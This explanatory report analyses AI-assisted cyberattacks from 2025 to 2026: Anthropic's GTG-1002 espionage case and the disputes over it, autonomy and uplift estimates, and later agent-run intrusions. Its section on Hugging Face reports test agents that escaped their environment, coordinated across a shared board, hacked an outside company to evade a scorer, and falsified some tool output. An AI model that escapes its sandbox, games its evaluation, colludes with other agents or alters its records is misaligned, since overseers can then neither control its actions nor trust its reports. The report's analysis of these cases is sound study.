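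The security company Volexity studied the attacks from the victims' side. In a report of 8 October, which The Stack also describes, it assessed with high confidence that a group it calls UTA0388, which it believes has links to China, was using language models. Volexity had no access to the group's conversations with a model, so it inferred this from the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and from decisions that made no sense. This evidence is less direct than a developer's logs, but Volexity also published technical indicators that other defenders could use to look for the group.

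### Indicators, methods and missing details

The espionage campaign looks better attested than it is because official documents describe it. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) discussed it at length in a letter asking Dario Amodei to testify, but the letter's footnotes cite only Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal article published the same day. MITRE's catalogue entry also restates Anthropic's account. These documents show that people took the report seriously, but they add no evidence that it is true.

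Some retellings exaggerated the campaign. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, otherwise the best article on the dispute, opens by stating that Anthropic reported breaches of at least 30 organisations. Anthropic reported about 30 targets and a handful of breaches. At the December hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country", although Graham's written testimony described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Some of those companies may be American, but Anthropic has not said so.

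Security specialists complained most about the absence of indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that "there's nothing in the report" for anyone wanting to act on it. If Orrin Marine had been one of the thirty targets, the report would have given its staff nothing to search their records for, and they would have known about the attack only if Anthropic or the authorities told them. A security specialist who writes as djnn complained in The Stack that hardly anything in the report could be verified.

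Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, replied in CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the recipients included other leading AI developers.

Klein's reply answers only part of the complaint. Private sharing can protect people, and it avoids showing attackers which of their machines investigators have found. But it gives everyone else no way to test the account, and Volexity had published indicators for an active group a month earlier. Anthropic did publish indicators with its September 2026 report, which experts largely applauded, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026).

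Beaumont also objected that the group used off-the-shelf techniques that defenders already know how to detect. Anthropic agrees about the techniques, and Graham testified that the campaign applied existing methods at scale and produced no fundamentally new ones. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thinks critics who dwell on this have missed the point. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, he called the attacks trivial and said he was worried that the AI had largely run the sequence itself. Beaumont's point undercuts Anthropic's description of the operation as "highly sophisticated", at least for the break-ins themselves. It may also help explain why most of them failed.

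If the novelty was in how the AI linked the steps, a sceptic would most want to see the details of that linking. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign. But CyberScoop quotes her as saying that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated, which ones standard tools could have done as well, where the model had made things up, or how often people had to step in.

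Anthropic has answered some of this imprecisely, with worked examples that give ranges of hours for Claude and minutes for the operators. The examples do not show how many attempts failed or how long the operators spent checking false results. Anthropic's accounts also differ on how often the model made errors. The full report says Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. The summary for general readers says Claude "occasionally hallucinated credentials". Graham told Congress that the models "frequently hallucinated" and gave false credentials as an example. An error rate would have settled the matter, and Anthropic must have had the records to estimate one.

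Klein told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers attacked "literally with the click of a button", according to VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon*. He also mentioned the button to CyberScoop, but said that building the framework behind it took a great deal of human work and was the hardest part of the system. The two remarks are compatible, but a reader who saw only the first would have a poor idea of what another group would need to do the same thing.

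### The correction and the question of plausibility

Anthropic made one factual correction, which greatly reduced the reported peak speed of the attack. Its online summary of 13 November gave the speed as thousands of requests per second. The next day Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". A burst of 3,000 requests would last about a second at the speed first published, but nearly 17 minutes at three requests per second.

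The corrected rate is still too high for a person typing each request, so it supports Anthropic's claim that software was driving the model. It is weak evidence about how well the model performed, because a framework that gives small jobs to many copies of a model will produce a lot of requests even if most of the jobs fail. Anthropic corrected the error quickly and publicly, which counts in its favour, but the wrong figure was in the company's announcement on the day most of the press read it.

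Some specialists doubted that the model could have done what Anthropic described. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could get AI models to do things that nobody else could. *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, from heise online, quotes him asking why the models would give attackers 90% of what they want while everyone else has to put up with flattery, obstruction and hallucinations.

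Part of the answer is that the attackers also had to deal with hallucinations, and most of their attempts failed. Those results would be poor for a company that hires a penetration tester and expects reliable findings about its own network, but a spy with thirty targets can be content with a few successes. Tentler's comparison also treats Anthropic's percentage as a success rate, when it was an estimate of how the AI and the humans divided the work.

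Academic specialists interviewed by Live Science mostly found the account broadly credible but thought it exaggerated the degree of automation. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found several details believable, including the division of the attack into small tasks, the false findings that people had to correct and the small number of successes. A company inventing a frightening story would have had little reason to include such unflattering details. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, considered the operation a hybrid under human direction and thought ordinary scripts and existing frameworks could achieve similar efficiency. She objected to how the campaign was described but did not suggest that it never happened.

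### Anthropic's motive and the attackers' choice of model

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. He was replying to Chris Murphy, an American senator who had reacted to the report with alarm. The Stack quotes LeCun as telling Murphy that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were playing him. Daniel Card, a security specialist, called the affair a "marketing stunt".

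Anthropic used the case politically. Graham asked Congress for government testing of AI models, better sharing of threat information, and support for defenders. He also argued for keeping advanced chips from China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Restrictions on open models were not among the three things he said should happen immediately, so his testimony is not evidence of the specific plan that LeCun suspected. LeCun also had an interest in the matter, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy on releasing models openly.

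A company can profit from publishing something true, and to publish, Anthropic had to admit that spies had fooled its model and used its product for up to two weeks before anyone there noticed. The company's record on a similar claim is a better reason for caution. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then its chief information security officer, wrote that a Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code with trivial prompting. According to The Stack, the security researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the bug and the fix in Clinton's example. Clinton then explained that he had written for a broad, non-expert audience.

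Other critics thought the attackers' behaviour made little sense. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would do better to build something in-house than to use an American model whose maker watches for abuse and has a large security team. She concluded that "they did want to be seen", perhaps to show the US government what China's hackers could do. The security commentator known as the Grugq asked why China's hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI.

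Judging by Graham's testimony, the group probably chose Claude simply because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. Government-linked hackers used American models quite regularly that year, as the Vietnamese case and Google's findings show, so the choice was less odd than Saade thought. The group lost some accounts and a few weeks' work when it was discovered, but it presumably still had its framework.

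Saade's theory also doesn't fit well with how hard the attackers tried to hide. A group that wanted headlines didn't need a private network to disguise its traffic, or a large set of accounts that each did a small part of the job. It could have been hiding just well enough to look serious before being caught, but then almost any behaviour would fit the theory. Her underlying question is still useful because the answer affects how representative Anthropic's evidence is. If capable state groups do most of this work on private models, American developers will detect only the cases where the attackers accepted the risk of using a monitored service.

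### The attribution to China

Anthropic stated with "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but its November report did not explain why. The report also did not say how the company had learned of the attack, as The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out. Klein and Graham later gave some of the reasons for the attribution.

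- **Infrastructure.** Graham cited technical evidence from the network that the group used to reach Claude and hide its location. Klein told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and the group's behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers.
- **Targets.** The list matched what Klein took to be the goals of China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service.
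- **Working hours.** The operators kept a nine-to-six day, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that they observed lunch breaks.

The infrastructure is potentially the strongest of these kinds of evidence. Hackers share and copy each other's equipment, but a private network that investigators have already tied to one group is hard for another group to use. Outsiders can examine this evidence least, because Anthropic has published none of it. The targets' identities would also be informative, but outsiders know only that they were "technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and governments", which would interest the spies of many countries.

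The working hours are the weakest evidence, because Beijing shares its office hours with Singapore, Manila and Perth, and an impostor could keep them deliberately. The holiday narrows the possibilities more, but neither Klein nor Graham named it, so outsiders cannot compare it with other countries' holidays. CyberScoop treats these details as circumstantial, and Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

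The clues are of the kinds investigators ordinarily use, and together they make a Chinese group the most likely culprit. But Anthropic assigned the "high confidence" rating itself and has kept most of the evidence private. MITRE more cautiously calls the group a "likely China nexus" actor in its catalogue, which leaves more room for doubt about how close the group is to the Chinese government.

China denied involvement in general terms. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the specifics, called such accusations groundless and said that China opposes hacking (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). He was answering a Bloomberg reporter who had wrongly described the campaign as one against Anthropic itself. Lin offered no evidence against the claim, although The Star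 used the word "refuting" in its headline. Governments routinely deny espionage whether or not they are responsible, so his answer hardly changes the probability that China was responsible.

### What no victim or government has confirmed

No organisation is known to have come forward as a victim of GTG-1002, and no government appears to have published its own findings about the campaign. Claims about the number of successful break-ins, the value of the stolen data and the link to the Chinese state therefore depend on Anthropic's reading of its own records. Those records may be very good, because investigators could compare the data Claude received with the findings in its output. But Anthropic has not explained what it required to count an intrusion as "validated", or said whether any victim confirmed one.

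The victims' silence is weak evidence against the account, because companies seldom disclose that spies have been in their networks and intelligence agencies have their own reasons to keep quiet. GTG-2002 should be easier to confirm. Staff would find a ransom note hard to miss, and some victims would have had a legal duty to report the loss of patient records. But Anthropic did not name any of those 17 organisations either, so outsiders cannot match its account to a breach that a hospital or government office has reported.

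A government could have added evidence at the House Committee on Homeland Security's December hearing, but none of the four witnesses represented a government agency. Representative Dale Strong asked Graham how much the Department of Homeland Security and CISA could see of such incidents, and Graham said he was not familiar with the specifics. Representative Josh Brecheen wanted to thank whichever part of the department had worked with Anthropic on the case. Graham could not name one and offered to follow up.

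## Autonomy: how much of an attack the AI carries out by itself

Anthropic described GTG-1002, the espionage campaign of September 2025, as a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention". CyberScoop wrote in its headline that the campaign "still required a ton of human work". Both descriptions are fair, because people use "autonomous" to mean at least three different things.

Autonomy of execution is about who carries out the steps. If an intruder at Orrin Marine, the invented manufacturer, tells an agent to try a stolen password on every server and the agent does it, the agent has executed that stage alone. Autonomy of decision is about who approves the next stage. If the password opens the payroll server but logging in there might set off an alarm, either the intruder or the agent has to decide whether to risk it. Autonomy of purpose is about who wanted the attack. A foreign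 navy may want Orrin's drawings, which the agent has no use for.

An attack can have more of one kind of autonomy and less of another. The extortionist of August 2025 let Claude choose which files to steal and work out how much to demand, whereas the GTG-1002 spies made the final choice of data themselves. Anthropic still considered the spies' campaign more autonomous, because people stepped in much less often even though the attack was larger.

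Attacks that run without people also predate AI agents. NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017, spread between machines without anyone approving each infection. But its developers had fixed its methods in advance, so it could not spread through a network where those methods failed. A coding agent can read an error message and try something else, so it can keep working unsupervised in situations that nobody planned for.

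### The 80 to 90 percent estimate

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in GTG-1002. It inferred this from the operation's speed, number of requests and pattern of activity, but published no calculation. It also put the human operators' share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", which is a broader category than tactical work if it includes preparation.

Anthropic's two worked examples allow a rough check because they give a range of hours for Claude and a range of minutes for the operator. The operator's share of the time is the operator's minutes divided by the total time.

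| Example | Claude | Operator | Lowest human share | Highest human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 2 of 242 minutes, or 0.8% | 10 of 70 minutes, or 14% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 5 of 365 minutes, or 1.4% | 20 of 140 minutes, or 14% |

The lowest human shares combine the operator's quickest work with Claude's slowest, and the highest do the reverse. If the operator and Claude were quick on the same jobs, the human share was 3 to 5%. Measured by time, Claude did at least 86% of the work in these examples and probably about 95%, which is more than Anthropic claimed for the whole campaign.

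Measuring by time overstates Claude's contribution, though. Scanning a large network takes a while whether a person or Claude starts the scan, and the table lists all of that time as Claude's work. The examples also leave out much of what people did.

The largest omission is the framework, which Jacob Klein of Anthropic called the hardest part of the system to build. Anthropic has not reported how long people spent on it, so this example uses an invented figure of 240 hours, or six weeks for one programmer. If the group had completed both examples, at their slowest, against all thirty targets, Claude would have spent 300 hours and the operators 15, a human share of about 5% without the framework. Most attempts failed, so these hours overstate the work. Adding the 240 hours raises the human share to 46%. If the group then used the same framework on 300 targets, the share would fall to about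 12%. The framework only has to be built once, and an attacker who downloads a ready-made one such as PentAGI avoids most of that work.

The operators also had to check Claude's results. Klein said Claude would hand over a list of a target's systems and wait for a person to review it before testing those systems for weaknesses. CyberScoop counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checked the output or sent Claude back to work. The minutes in the two examples were spent reviewing findings that turned out to be right, and outsiders don't know how many more minutes the operators spent on credentials that did not work.

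People also chose the targets. Typing in a target's name takes seconds, so it adds almost nothing to a count of steps or minutes, but the rest of the attack depends on it. Claude did none of the skilled work of identifying which thirty organisations hold something a government wants.

A more basic objection is that the share of steps an AI carries out is a poor measure of difficulty. If an agent at Orrin tries 600 passwords and a person notices that one of them belongs to the engineer who keeps the drawings, the agent has done 600 of the 601 steps, but the theft depended on what the person noticed. Nobody calls ordinary scanning software an autonomous attacker, though it already carries out a great many of the steps in an intrusion.

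The objection is right about skill, but the estimate still shows how much one operator can do. At two to ten minutes per approval, a person who did nothing else could approve between 48 and 240 exploits in an eight-hour day. Klein, who estimated that the same work would take a team of about ten people, added that "you still need a human operator". The supply of skilled people used to limit how many organisations a group could attack at once, and the argument that the 2025 models are not catastrophically dangerous relies partly on that limit. The estimate doesn't show that the attacks were any better. Tiffany Saade, the Cisco researcher, accepted that tools like Claude gave attackers speed and scale, but asked whether agents would also make attacks more sophisticated.

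### Attacks with fewer human decisions

Attackers in 2026 handed more decisions to AI. The table compares the main cases by who carried out the steps, who decided what came next and who wanted the attack.

| Attack | Steps | Decisions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Mostly Claude | People, at each major stage | State-linked group |
| GTG-20006, reported September 2026 | AI workflows for much of the operation | Agents for rebuilding malware, people for targets | State-linked group |
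| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Agents, alongside conventional hacking | Largely agents, once people had apparently chosen the first targets | Unidentified operator |
| CyberStrikeAI, October 2026 | 44 agents | A structured process run by the platform | Unidentified operator |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Agents | Agents | Unidentified operator |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents | Agents | Nobody ordered it |

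Anthropic reported that GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operation, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies and makers of drone parts. AI workflows researched and registered web domains, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for successful break-ins.

Malware normally works only until defenders find it and update their security products to detect it. The attacker then has to spend time and money building something new. GTG-20006 used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild it when they did. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the instructions behind the workflows, so no person had to notice that a tool had stopped working or decide to replace it.

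This is real decision-making autonomy, but only over a narrow question with a clear answer, since a security product either detects a file or does not. People made the decisions that needed more judgment. For example, the group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used the guests' details to single out people connected with Ukraine, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the idea came from Claude. Across its 2026 cases, Anthropic found that people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. It also hedged its most worrying conclusion, writing that "at least in theory" a capable attacker could now get past new detections faster than defenders could produce them.

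In the attack on Taiwan's government, the AI did more by itself. The Israeli security company Dream found an online archive of the attackers' working files and published its analysis on 12 August 2026. The attackers had built a framework from Hermes and OpenClaw, two free platforms for running AI agents. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), the framework ran up to eight agents at a time and launched 12 waves of attacks over about four days in early July. It broke into 85 employee accounts, mainly by guessing predictable passwords, and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

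The agents made many of the choices between waves. They scored possible routes into the government's systems by their chance of success and put more effort into the promising ones. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that they changed tactics when a route failed. They also searched published security research for methods that suited the target, and they checked one another's findings. The framework discarded seven false results, including an apparent database flaw that was only an email server responding too slowly. The operators in GTG-1002 had spent time on this kind of checking, so handing it to agents removed one of the main reasons for keeping a person involved.

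The evidence that the agents judged well is weaker. Before its most successful attack, the framework calculated a 99% probability that the method would work, and 84 of the 85 stolen accounts (98.8%) then gave access to internal systems. This result does not validate the forecast, although SecureWorld treats it as doing so. The forecast gave the chance that the method would work at all, not the share of accounts on which it would work, and one success cannot show whether a 99% forecast was well calibrated.

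Taiwan's government confirmed the attack, whereas no victim of GTG-1002 has confirmed that campaign. The Ministry of Digital Affairs told reporters that its monitoring units had detected an "abnormal attack" in July and that a series of alerts began on 20 July, according to Al-Monitor's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month AI driven hacking campaign* (2026). The 12 waves Dream documented had ended by that date.

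Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports the ministry's view that the attackers combined conventional hacking with AI agents, and the Taipei Times (2026) also mentions manual operations. The ministry did not call the attack fully autonomous, and Dream called it "near-autonomous". In CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, Dream cautioned that building a system that works at this level takes careful adjustment and more than "just" running a model. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told SecureWorld that people appeared to have chosen the initial targets and objectives.

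The operation then expanded from those initial targets to government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. This expansion matters more for autonomy because the agents may have picked these organisations themselves. If so, they took over some of the target selection that people had kept in every earlier case. But Dream wrote only that "the attacker" expanded the operation, which could mean the person or the software. It is also unclear whether the organisations were breached. Lagonsin writes that the campaign "moved into" them, whereas the passage CyberScoop quotes from Dream's analysis describes scanning them for weaknesses, which is much less serious than breaking in.

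The number of agents used in an attack is a poor guide to its results. One example is CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool for penetration testing. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes what TrendAI, a division of the security company Trend Micro, found on three servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan and left exposed. On one server, CyberStrikeAI divided an attack among 44 agents, from reconnaissance to a final report. In a short period in October, it carried out "validation activity" against at least 19 organisations, checking whether suspected weaknesses were real, and produced a report on each in the same format.

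The operators of the other two servers relied more on their own skill. One led the attack personally and used a language model to speed up planning and write tools. In a 24-day campaign, this person stole land records, commercial records, login details and emails from a server that still had its factory password. The other operator used AI only to develop tools and scripts, and ran at least six campaigns between January and October. The most automated of the three operations checked 19 organisations for weaknesses, but that is a smaller achievement than stealing one organisation's email, so it did not obviously do the most damage. TrendAI's summary was that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", although AI had enlarged the attackers' workforce.

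### Google's exploit_agent

Google made the strongest claim about autonomy on 16 November 2026, when it reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time". In April, Sandra Joyce of Google Threat Intelligence had said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet common (Mitchell, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*, 2026). By September, Google had described a criminal group whose agents harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026).

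Google's researchers found the system, which they named exploit_agent, on an exposed server. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains how it worked. When a software maker publishes a patch, anyone can compare the old code with the new and infer which flaw the patch repairs. The system made this comparison continuously for widely used programs. When a patch appeared, the system's agents worked out the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it against computers that did not yet have the fix. Unlike in the GTG-1002 campaign, no human operator had to approve the attack.

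People still decided what the system was for. Someone put it together, and a configuration file contained instructions for where the user should enter the access keys for the AI models. The stolen data on the server came from French media, entertainment and education websites, which suggests that the operator preferred certain kinds of victims. Google inferred from comments in the code that the operator spoke Russian, but did not name a group or state.

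The stolen data shows that the operator broke into something, but not how many of the break-ins ran unattended from start to finish. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. In a statement with its report, Google wrote that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", which is a strong conclusion to draw without that number. Google also saw other frameworks in use, including one called CAIRN in activity against an American aerospace organisation, so its general warning is based on more than one server.

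Google found that these tools sacrificed stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces, which may explain why some attackers keep people involved. A criminal who attacks whatever websites are unpatched that week can tolerate the traces, because the attack may be over before anyone reacts. Discussing the group that needed only six hours, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, predicted that criminals would favour "attacks that are faster than we can respond to". A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for two years has more to lose from one careless login. So human approval in an espionage campaign isn't good evidence that the AI could not have continued alone, because the group may not have wanted it to.

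### Several "first" autonomous attacks

Three of these operations have been called the first autonomous attack, each with a different qualification. Anthropic called GTG-1002 the first documented attack "largely" executed without human intervention at scale. CyberScoop called the Taiwan attack the first publicly known autonomous AI hack against a government target. Google described a third operation as the first to automate both vulnerability discovery and exploitation with no human involved.

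Headlines tend to omit these qualifications. On 12 August 2026, a Tom's Hardware headline called an attack "end-to-end autonomous" that Dream's own analysis had called "near-autonomous". SecureWorld's headline called the same attack "fully autonomous", although its article describes people choosing the targets. Three months later, CyberScoop called exploit_agent the first fully automated attack, which appears to contradict the earlier headlines.

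The claims about Taiwan and GTG-1002 conflict on one point, because Anthropic wrote in 2025 that Claude had gained access to confirmed high-value targets, including government agencies. If GTG-1002 was autonomous enough to count, Taiwan's government was not the first such victim. If it was not, Anthropic's own claim to a "first" depends heavily on the word "largely". There is no agreed number of human approvals at which an attack stops being autonomous, so a security company can nearly always find a definition under which its latest discovery is new.

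A first report may also come long after the first attack. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd said of the Taiwan attack, "It's the first one we've heard about." Dream, TrendAI and Google all learned of these operations because attackers had left files exposed online. More careful attackers may have done the same earlier without anyone finding out.

### Intrusions nobody ordered

A person intended each of those attacks, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. An agent passes an ExploitGym task by exploiting a given flaw in a practice target and retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. Agents escaped the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised part of the systems that run Hugging Face's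 service. They gained administrator-level control of one group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI did not know this was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and concluded the next day that its agents were probably responsible.

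Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents assigned work to others, and one long-running agent sent around a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined the attack.

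The agents were trying to pass their tests. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited, which the test's designers had not realised. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to evade, so an agent that submitted its flag would have passed.

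The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks, which suggests it was more than a simple malfunction, even though their motive was narrow and partly mistaken. They joined because the research seemed useful to the other agents on the board and because they were generally inclined to help those agents. METR also saw agents risk failing their own tasks to produce information for the others.

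"Autonomy of purpose" therefore only partly describes the incident. OpenAI gave the agents the goal of passing the test, and the agents chose to break into another company to pursue it. Juraj Jánošík of ESET thought in 2025 that a model acting without a human-given purpose was still far off. The incident doesn't strictly prove him wrong, but it makes his view less reassuring, because a harmless purpose was enough to lead to an attack on an outside company.

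METR's findings are limited because its investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They also could not query the unreleased model, and OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR reports no further redactions that mattered to its conclusions. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool output that agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small tests aimed at the scorer rather than at people, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Agents that can alter their own records are a problem for future investigations too, because developers' logs are the main evidence for most of the campaigns in Anthropic's reports.

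OpenAI emphasises that the models did not have the safeguards of its commercial products, and that the main one was a prototype it never intended to release. This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary user's coding agent. It is less relevant to the danger of a developer's own testing, because developers often weaken safeguards deliberately to measure a model's full ability. Hugging Face was not a customer of the prototype and had no say in how OpenAI tested it.

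The problem extends beyond OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. These incidents vary in seriousness, so they cannot all be counted as intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, but their number makes a single badly designed test a less convincing explanation.

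Since July 2026, it has no longer been true in general that frontier models are unlikely to attack anyone unless a person tells them to, at least under test conditions. The judgment that current models are not dangerous can no longer rest on that claim, but researchers can still defend it on other grounds. The agents did limited damage, they were pursuing a test score rather than harm, and OpenAI argues that its product safeguards would have recognised the activity as unsafe. Evan Hubinger called current models low-risk in September, when the Hugging Face attack was already public, so he evidently did not consider the attack decisive.

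The agents' narrow motive explains why they lost interest in Hugging Face when they found nothing useful about the scorer, but it would not have protected a hospital whose computers held what they were looking for. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last such warning.

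In GTG-1002, people built the framework, named the targets and approved each major stage. The break-in at Hugging Face involved newer models working together in large numbers, so it is not evidence that the Claude of September 2025 would have attacked thirty organisations on its own.

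## Uplift: how much difference AI makes to the attacker

An AI can do most of the work in an attack and still make little difference to the result. Suppose an intruder asks a coding agent to scan every machine that Orrin Marine, the invented manufacturer, exposes to the internet. The agent does the whole job, but a free scanner would have done it just as quickly. Later the intruder gets stuck at an unfamiliar database, asks a chatbot one question and uses the answer to copy the payroll, a theft that would have failed without the chatbot's help.

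Uplift is the gap between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would achieve without it. In a fair comparison, the attacker without AI has the best other tools available, such as scanners, published exploits and a search engine, because real attackers already have them. The comparison also has to be between the same attacker with and without AI, or at least between similar attackers. If skilled hackers adopt AI sooner than unskilled ones, hackers who use AI will do better than those who don't, even if the AI doesn't help them.

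Nobody can observe the same attack both with and without AI. Researchers get closest with experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without a model. For real attacks, investigators have to estimate what the attacker would have managed without AI, and they rarely explain how they made the estimate.

### Speed, scale and depth

In its 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic assesses uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. It doesn't define these terms, but its cases suggest what they mean. In one example of speed, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In an example of scale, another affiliate ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left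 inside.

Depth seems to mean how far an attacker gets into each victim's systems. Anthropic found that these criminals often did not understand the networks they were stealing from. They gave Claude a general goal, such as retrieving data with a stolen password, and Claude worked out where the data was and how to get it.

These examples show what attackers did with AI, but not what they could have done without it. The search of 1.8 million apps relied on TruffleHog, a free program that finds leaked keys without a language model. Claude may have saved the operator some programming, but the scale of the search was probably due more to the ten rented servers that downloaded the apps.

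Anthropic also describes uplift in two ways, as a boost in capability and as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and the two can differ. If an agent helps someone steal Orrin's payroll files in three hours instead of three days, the thief has become more capable, but the harm to Orrin is the same unless its staff would have caught the slower thief.

The effect of uplift also depends on who gets it. Suppose AI lets 1,000 novices who previously could not break into any company break into one a month each, and lets 20 experts go from two a month to 20. Each expert gains far more than each novice, but the novices together add 1,000 break-ins a month and the experts add 360. The experts' extra victims are likely to be better defended and more valuable. Experts can also correct an agent's mistakes and take over when it gets stuck, while a novice who leaves everything to the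 agent is limited to what it can do.

### The estimate of ten people

The best-known estimate of uplift in the 2025 campaigns is Jacob Klein's, who told CyberScoop that the work would have taken a team of about ten people. This is an estimate of labour saved, so it concerns speed and scale. Klein did not say how long the ten people would have needed or what software they would have used. Jen Easterly's complaint that outsiders could not tell which tasks standard tools would have done as well therefore applies to his estimate. If five people with good scripts could have done the job, the AI saved half as much labour as the estimate suggests.

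Even if the number is right, the uplift depends on whether the attacker could have found the ten people. An intelligence service can hire them. The AI saved such a group some salaries and perhaps some time, but it probably did not enable an operation the group could not have carried out otherwise. Sevan Hayrapet, a security researcher at 0labs, made this point in AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks*, written soon after Anthropic's announcement. He called the impact on a well-resourced state actor marginal, "more a proof-of-concept", and expected the real uplift to come when less-resourced groups gained the same autonomy.

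A lone criminal usually can't recruit nine skilled accomplices, and if he did, he would have to trust them and share the money. Using AI to save the same labour could decide whether he attempts a campaign at all. So the espionage campaign, which got most of the attention, may be one of the weaker examples of uplift from 2025.

### What the 832 banned accounts show

The study of 832 banned accounts by Guru and colleagues covers many more attackers but does not measure uplift. Anthropic banned the accounts between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated systems or investigators found them. Guru and colleagues sorted the accounts' activity into ATT&CK's categories and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

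The score adds three components: how threatening the actor is, how much the model contributed to the harm the actor asked for, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional cyber risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues added the components instead so that partial evidence would still count. Someone who builds working malware but has no known victim would score zero under multiplication, though a defender would still want to know about that person.

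Adding the component scores is a sensible way to decide whom to investigate but a poor way to measure uplift, because an account can score highly even when the model made little difference. Suppose each component counts for a third of the total (these weights are invented). A notorious gang that attacks a hospital and asks Claude only to tidy up a script could get full marks for threat and impact and almost none for the model's contribution. It would score about 67 out of 100, even though it would have attacked the hospital without Claude.

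The study's most quoted result is that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated operations easier, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Catching more of the serious attackers would raise the share even if attackers had not changed.

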